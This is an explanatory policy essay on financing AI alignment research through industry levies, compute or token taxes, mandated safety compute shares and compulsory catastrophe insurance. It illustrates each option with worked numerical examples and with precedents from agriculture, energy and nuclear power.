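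The corrective tax would work even if the government returned all $115 billion to citizens, and spending all of it on research would waste most of the money. The levy would be worthwhile even if computing did no harm. If research later made models safer, the corrective tax rate should fall, but the levy should fall only when there was less research worth doing.

### A levy of 5 each

Suppose a government collects 5 from each of the five parties and spends the 25 on research. Each party's net gain rises from 1.8 to 5. All five would vote for this levy, because an equal charge of t gives each a net gain of 2√(5t) − t, which is largest when t is 5.

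The vote changes if one party is an enthusiast with a valuation of 3 and the others have valuations of 0.5. All three levies below raise 25.

| Who pays | Enthusiast pays | Each of the others pays | Enthusiast's net gain | Net gain of each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No levy | 9 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| Equal levy | 5 | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| Levy in proportion to valuation | 15 | 2.5 | 15 | 2.5 |
| Levy mostly on the enthusiast | 19 | 1.5 | 11 | 3.5 |

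Every levy raises the group's net gain from 21 to 25, but four of the five parties would vote against the first two. Everyone gains only if the enthusiast pays about three quarters of the cost. A charge on sales or chips would split the cost that way only by chance, because the largest company might not be the one that values alignment research most.

The government may also be unable to charge some parties. The next table returns to the case of five equal parties, with the government setting the levy that is best for those it can charge.

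| Parties that pay | Each pays | Total research | Net gain of each payer | Net gain of each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 5 | none outside |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

A levy on only three of the five parties raises the group's net gain from 9 to 21, so an incomplete levy is much better than none. Under such a levy, outsiders gain twice as much as payers. But if the government made those three pay for the full 25, each would gain only 1.67, slightly less than without a levy. A party that left a levy covering all five would raise its gain from 5 to 8, so it would leave if moving cost less than 3.

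### Industries that tax themselves

In *Implementing a National Technology Strategy with Self-Organizing Industry Investment Boards*, Romer (1993) proposed a levy that companies would vote to impose on themselves. Firms in an industry would petition the US Secretary of Commerce, who would hold a hearing to check that they had a genuine shared need. They would then vote on a tax on their sales, capped by law at about 2%. If enough of them agreed, every firm would have to pay. The money would go to private research boards, and each firm would choose which board received its share. A firm that disliked all the boards could start another.

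The boards could fund only work that the whole industry could use, and they could not lobby. The tax would apply to goods sold in the United States, wherever they were made, but not to exports. A company could not avoid the tax by moving its factory, so it is a better model for AI than a tax on data centres.

Congress never enacted the plan, and economists who discussed it with Romer doubted parts of it. Zvi Griliches pointed out that a small firm could still free-ride by sending its share to a board with a pet project and leaving larger firms to support the important research. He also thought that firms might vote no, because competition would pass the benefits of shared research on to customers. Michael Katz expected the government to be drawn into deciding which firms belonged to which industry, and he expected foreign governments to refund the tax to companies they owned.

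A further problem for alignment is that the public has no vote. Suppose the five parties are labs, and the research benefits the rest of the public as much as it benefits all five labs together. The optimum rises from 25 to 100, but the labs still vote for 25. This kind of levy stops labs from free-riding on one another but doesn't make them account for the harm an accident would do to everyone else.

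Romer's closest model was the farm marketing order, which dates from a 1937 law. An order normally takes effect if two thirds of a crop's growers vote for it, or if the growers who vote for it produce two thirds of the crop. Growers usually vote again every six years. When Romer wrote, about three quarters of the orders collected money for research, development and promotion. About half also restricted how much growers could sell, which Romer wanted to forbid. Frontier labs with the same legal powers could also restrict output, and some would describe this as a safety measure.

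American farmers also pay "check-offs" under separate laws. Cattle sellers have paid $1 a head since the 1980s. Producers nominate candidates for the board that spends the money, and the Secretary of Agriculture appoints its members from those nominees. Most of the money goes on promotion. In a 2014 study for the board, the economist Harry Kaiser estimated that each dollar had earned producers $11.20. That return goes to the people who control the money, and it includes any extra that consumers paid for beef. The Supreme Court upheld the charge in 2005. Because it is still $1, inflation has removed more than half of its value, which a percentage charge would have kept up better.

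Research charges in the energy industry fared worse once companies began to compete. State regulators let electric utilities recover their contributions to the Electric Power Research Institute from customers, but no law required them to contribute. Linda Cohen, another of Romer's discussants, said that Southern California Edison left when the industry became more competitive because it no longer wanted to share technology. The Gas Research Institute, which the gas industry ran under federal supervision, relied on a surcharge of a cent or two per thousand cubic feet of pipeline gas. As pipelines started competing for customers, the surcharge put those that collected it at a disadvantage, and regulators phased it out between 1998 and 2004.

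Frontier labs are more like those utilities than like cattle farmers, who hardly notice when a neighbour sells more. A research charge on labs would therefore have to apply to every company that sells in the market. Cohen suggested that in competitive industries, compelling everyone to take part may be the only way to sustain joint research.

### Australia's rural research corporations

Australia has the most developed system of research levies. The Department of Agriculture's *Research and development corporations* describes 15 bodies that spend levies on farming, fishing and forestry research, and sometimes on marketing. Rates differ by product. Rice growers pay A$5.94 a tonne for research, according to the Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry's *Rice levy*. The Parliament of Australia reported that in 2013–14 producers paid A$467 million through 99 levies and the government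 added A$238 million for research.

Industries own ten of the corporations, and a minister appoints the boards of the other five on the advice of a selection committee. Funding agreements restrict all 15 from paying for political campaigns. A fund controlled by AI companies would need this rule even more.

The government matches half of eligible spending, up to 0.5% of the value of the industry's output, according to AgriFutures Australia's *About your levy*. An industry with an output of A$1 billion and a levy of A$8 million would therefore receive A$5 million in matching funds, and raising the levy would not increase that amount.

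The Productivity Commission's *Rural research and development corporations* (2011) criticised this design. The commission, which advises the Australian government on economic policy, wanted to halve the cap over ten years and pay 20 cents for each levy dollar above it. Under that proposal, the same industry would have received A$3.6 million, but each further levy dollar would have brought in 20 cents. In its *Preliminary response*, the Australian Government refused to halve the cap. The corporations' council, the CRRDC, had opposed the cut and cited very high benefit-cost ratios. The commission did not dispute that the model had strengths, such as keeping public money away from useless research, but it asked for more robust evaluation of projects.

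The commission's main criticism, which also applies to alignment, was that the corporations did too little of the broader research that benefits people outside the industry, while the government paid for a lot of research that producers had good financial reasons to fund themselves. It proposed a separate, government-funded body for the broader research. Labs that controlled an AI levy would probably favour research that makes their products reliable in the same way, so the levy's board would need a majority of people with no stake in the companies.

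Levies also tend to last and multiply. Australia had four industry levies of all kinds in 1960 and 248 by 2023, according to the Productivity Commission's *Towards Levyathan?* (2023). The report found no guidelines for judging whether a proposed levy was worthwhile. *Tax reform should seriously look at industry levies* (Robson, 2024) calculated that these levies made up more than 90% of the country's taxes by number but less than 2% of tax revenue. An alignment levy with an expiry date would force legislators to check whether the research was still worth its cost.

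### Taxing chips and computing

Charles Jones, whose estimates of how much to spend on AI risk appeared earlier, has suggested that a tax on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models, could fund safety research (reported in Gilson 2026). Jones does not give a rate, but a 1% charge on Anthropic's $750 billion of computing commitments would raise $7.5 billion over several years, compared with the $1.6 billion that donors and governments committed to AI safety in 2026.

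The economist Brian Albrecht argues against taxing computing in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (Economic Forces, 2026). Computing is an input to drug discovery, weather forecasting and much else, and a well-known result by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees implies that governments should tax the final goods people buy rather than the inputs used to make them. A tax on an input raises the price of every product made with it and distorts how firms produce those products. Albrecht adds that computing may benefit outsiders, because firms learn from one another as the technology improves, in which case the right correction would be a subsidy.

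These objections are strongest against a high tax meant to slow automation or pay every citizen an income. The economic loss from a tax grows roughly with the square of its rate, so a 1% levy does about a hundredth of the damage of a 10% tax. Albrecht quotes the economist Anton Korinek's view that a compute tax would raise only "a little bit of money", but a sum that is small for a national budget could multiply what alignment researchers receive. The Diamond–Mirrlees result also assumes that production does not harm outsiders, which is disputed for frontier AI.

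Albrecht's practical objections are harder to answer. If the law taxed only AI computing, companies would label it as something else, and if it taxed all computing, it would reach video games and phones. Taxing the sale of a few kinds of advanced chip would be simpler, but chipmakers would have reason to design chips just below the tax threshold, as Nvidia did with export limits when the United States restricted sales to China. Companies could also move training to Canada or the Gulf states. A 30% charge might be large enough to justify moving a data centre, though a 1% charge probably would not.

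Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose taxing AI use where customers buy it. The tax would be a percentage of the bill for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Cloud companies would check the number of tokens, fall back on standard rates if that failed, and inspect the model as a last resort. A lab could not avoid the tax by moving its computers, because the tax would depend on where its customers were. Irwin and colleagues want the tax to replace revenue that governments may lose as AI displaces workers, but it could also fund research.

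However, a token tax would be a poor corrective tax for the dangers of frontier research, because it would exempt sales to other businesses and would not apply to a lab's use of its own models. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. Taxing only that part would make capability research a relatively more attractive use of chips.

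### When dearer compute makes AI safer

Even if nobody spent the proceeds on research, a compute tax could change how safely labs work. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled labs that buy compute and divide it between safety and performance. If a lab uses Xₛ for safety and Xₚ for performance, then

performance p = B·Xₚ^β

odds of avoiding disaster s = A·Xₛ^α / p^θ.

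A and B measure how productive each kind of work is, while α and β measure how fast results grow with compute. The exponent θ measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance rises. If a lab doubles both uses of compute, its odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). The odds rise if θ is less than α/β and fall if θ is greater.

Jensen and colleagues found numerically that when competing labs are identical, the same condition determines how the price of compute affects safety. More expensive compute increases safety if θ is greater than α/β, and cheaper compute increases it if θ is less. The table sets α and β at 0.5, so quadrupling compute doubles performance.

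| How fast safety gets harder (θ) | Odds of avoiding disaster when a lab doubles all its compute | Change in compute price that increases safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Up 19% | Lower |
| 1 | Unchanged | None |
| 1.5 | Down 16% | Higher |

A tax therefore helps in this model if alignment gets harder fast enough as AI systems improve. Nobody has measured θ for frontier systems, so the model shows what to measure but not whether prices should rise or fall.

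Subsidising one lab can also reduce safety. A small subsidy may bring a lagging lab closer to its rivals, which leads them all to cut safety. A very large subsidy increases safety because it puts the favoured lab so far ahead that it can be careful without losing its lead. Helping a safety-conscious lab reliably increases safety only if its rivals are much less worried about safety than it is. Jensen's summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, concludes that changing prices is not an especially promising policy. Tying a tax or discount to conduct, such as passing a safety audit, would probably work much better.

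### Requiring a third of research budgets

A government could also leave the money with the labs and regulate how they spend it. Gan notes that Yoshua Bengio and co-authors called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. That would be a large change. Anthropic, for example, estimated that safety received about 6% of its research compute in one week of 2026.

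Unlike a levy, a required share has the weakness that each company chooses its own projects. To see how much this matters, take the earlier version of the five-party example in which parties buy research for their own products separately from shared research, and the optimum is a total of 25 on each kind. Suppose the government orders each party to spend 10, which adds up to the ideal total of 50.

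| | Research for own products | Shared research | Net gain of each party |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 25 | 1 | 6.8 |
| Each must spend 10 on "safety" | 48.1 | 1.9 | 6.6 |
| Each pays 5 into a shared fund | 25 | 25 | 10 |

The parties obey the rule by spending nearly all the extra money on their own products, where it benefits them most. They end up slightly worse off than without the rule, even though nobody has lied about what counts as safety research. A levy half that size does far better because someone other than the parties spends it. The AI Futures Project's proposal addresses part of this problem by requiring a minimum share of compute for transparent safety research that other labs can use.

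Companies can also relabel other spending as safety research. Romer warned in 1993 that tax credits would make firms better at redefining their spending as research. Labs would have the same incentive under a required share, and fewer people would be able to check. Gan reports that cloud providers can tell whether a computer is training a model or serving customers, but that separating safety research from capability research is harder. Anthropic manages its compute as a single pool, and its 6% estimate relied on staff labeling a week of work as best they could.

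### Whether customers or capability research should give up the compute

A lab that moves chips to safety research has to take them from serving customers or from capability research. Gan compares the two sources in the same 18-month scenario as the work on racing labs.

Suppose the regulator allows customers to lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during those months. If the extra compute for safety comes only from customers, safety's share of the total can rise from 5% to 14.8%, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58% without delaying any new capability. Doing more of the safety work early lowers the risk further, because knowledge gained at the start protects against everything that follows. In the best such schedule Gan found, more than a third of all compute goes to safety at first, and the risk falls to 51%.

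Taking the compute from capability research gives safety researchers more time, but customers wait longer for better models and for the chips freed when capability research ends. The better source depends on how many of those chips customers could then use. In the baseline case, the compute should come only from customers' share if they could use more than about 63.5% of all compute. Otherwise, some should come from capability research as well.

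The answer also changes if capability research starts with more than about 64% of compute, because a small cut to a large research programme causes little delay. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes from this that extra safety compute should come from slowing capability research. But the 73% includes free users and the company's internal work, so the true research share could be below 64%. OpenAI spent about half of its compute budget on research and development in 2025, which would favour taking the compute from customers instead.

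Gan's equations can also show the effect of applying a rule like Bengio's to compute instead of money. A lab could reach the one-third share in two ways.

| How the lab meets the rule | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Chance of catastrophe | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% | none |
| Capability research gives up the compute | 36.7% | 18.3% | 45% | 47% | 1.8 months |
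| Customers give up the compute | 50% | 25% | 25% | 46% | none |

The risk is almost the same in both cases, but the second takes nearly half the compute that served customers. A lab in a race would favour the second, and might speed up as safety improved. A required share would therefore work better alongside a limit on capability research. Gan's model has only one lab, so it leaves out this response. The choice between customers and research stays the same if the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%.

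A regulator would have to choose a rule before knowing how well safety research works. Gan tested fixed rules on 13 possible versions of the technology. When safety work did not also advance capability, not knowing its productivity raised the risk by at most 0.15 percentage points compared with the best rule tested, under the same 11.5% limit on lost services. When safety work did advance capability, the increase could reach 5.9 points if customers could use all the compute that research released. An auditor who can tell whether a project makes models more capable may therefore be more useful to the regulator than a better forecast of safety research's productivity.

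The main rules for frontier labs neither set a minimum amount of safety research nor charge labs a levy to fund it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and the European Union's AI Act makes developers of the most capable general models assess and reduce serious risks. Gan points out that the White House accord of September 2026 doesn't set a share of compute for safety either. The accord's outside auditors could eventually count safety compute, but the labs would first have to agree on what to count.

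### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could be an indirect way to fund safety research jointly. Trout (2025) observes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers sometimes pay for safety research, audit the companies they cover and spread good practice, because accidents cost them money. Trout proposes that governments require labs to buy cover for catastrophic risks, ideally from a single specialised insurer or a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers).

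A single insurer covering every lab would have more reason to fund shared research than several insurers would. Suppose a project costs 3 and lowers the expected claims against each of five labs by 1. If each lab had a different insurer, each insurer would save only 1, so none would pay for the project alone. One insurer covering all five would save 5, so it would pay. The premiums would then work like a levy, except that the insurer would lose money if the research failed to prevent accidents, so it would have little reason to fund ordinary product work labeled as safety research.

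American nuclear power is a partial precedent. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, reactor operators set up a joint institute to inspect one another's plants and raise standards, and their mutual insurer requires them to be members.

But insurance also weakens a company's reason to be careful, since someone else pays for the damage. Trout asks whether the insurer's checks improve safety by more than the cover reduces it. Critics have found insurers that set prices too low to win customers, or accepted box-ticking in place of real precautions. A single insurer would not need to cut prices to win business, but if it were a mutual, the labs would own it and might prefer low premiums to strict inspections. Trout would ban pure captives, which are insurers that a company owns to cover only itself. A government could apply the mandate to every lab that sells in its territory, so that labs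 could not avoid it by moving abroad.

The insurer's incentive to prevent harm would also stop growing at its largest payout, much as a company's incentive does at bankruptcy. If the policy paid at most $50 billion (an invented figure), the insurer would gain no more from preventing a $5 trillion disaster than from preventing a $50 billion one. Trout works at a company that underwrites AI risks and so has an interest in such mandates, though the company did not fund the article.
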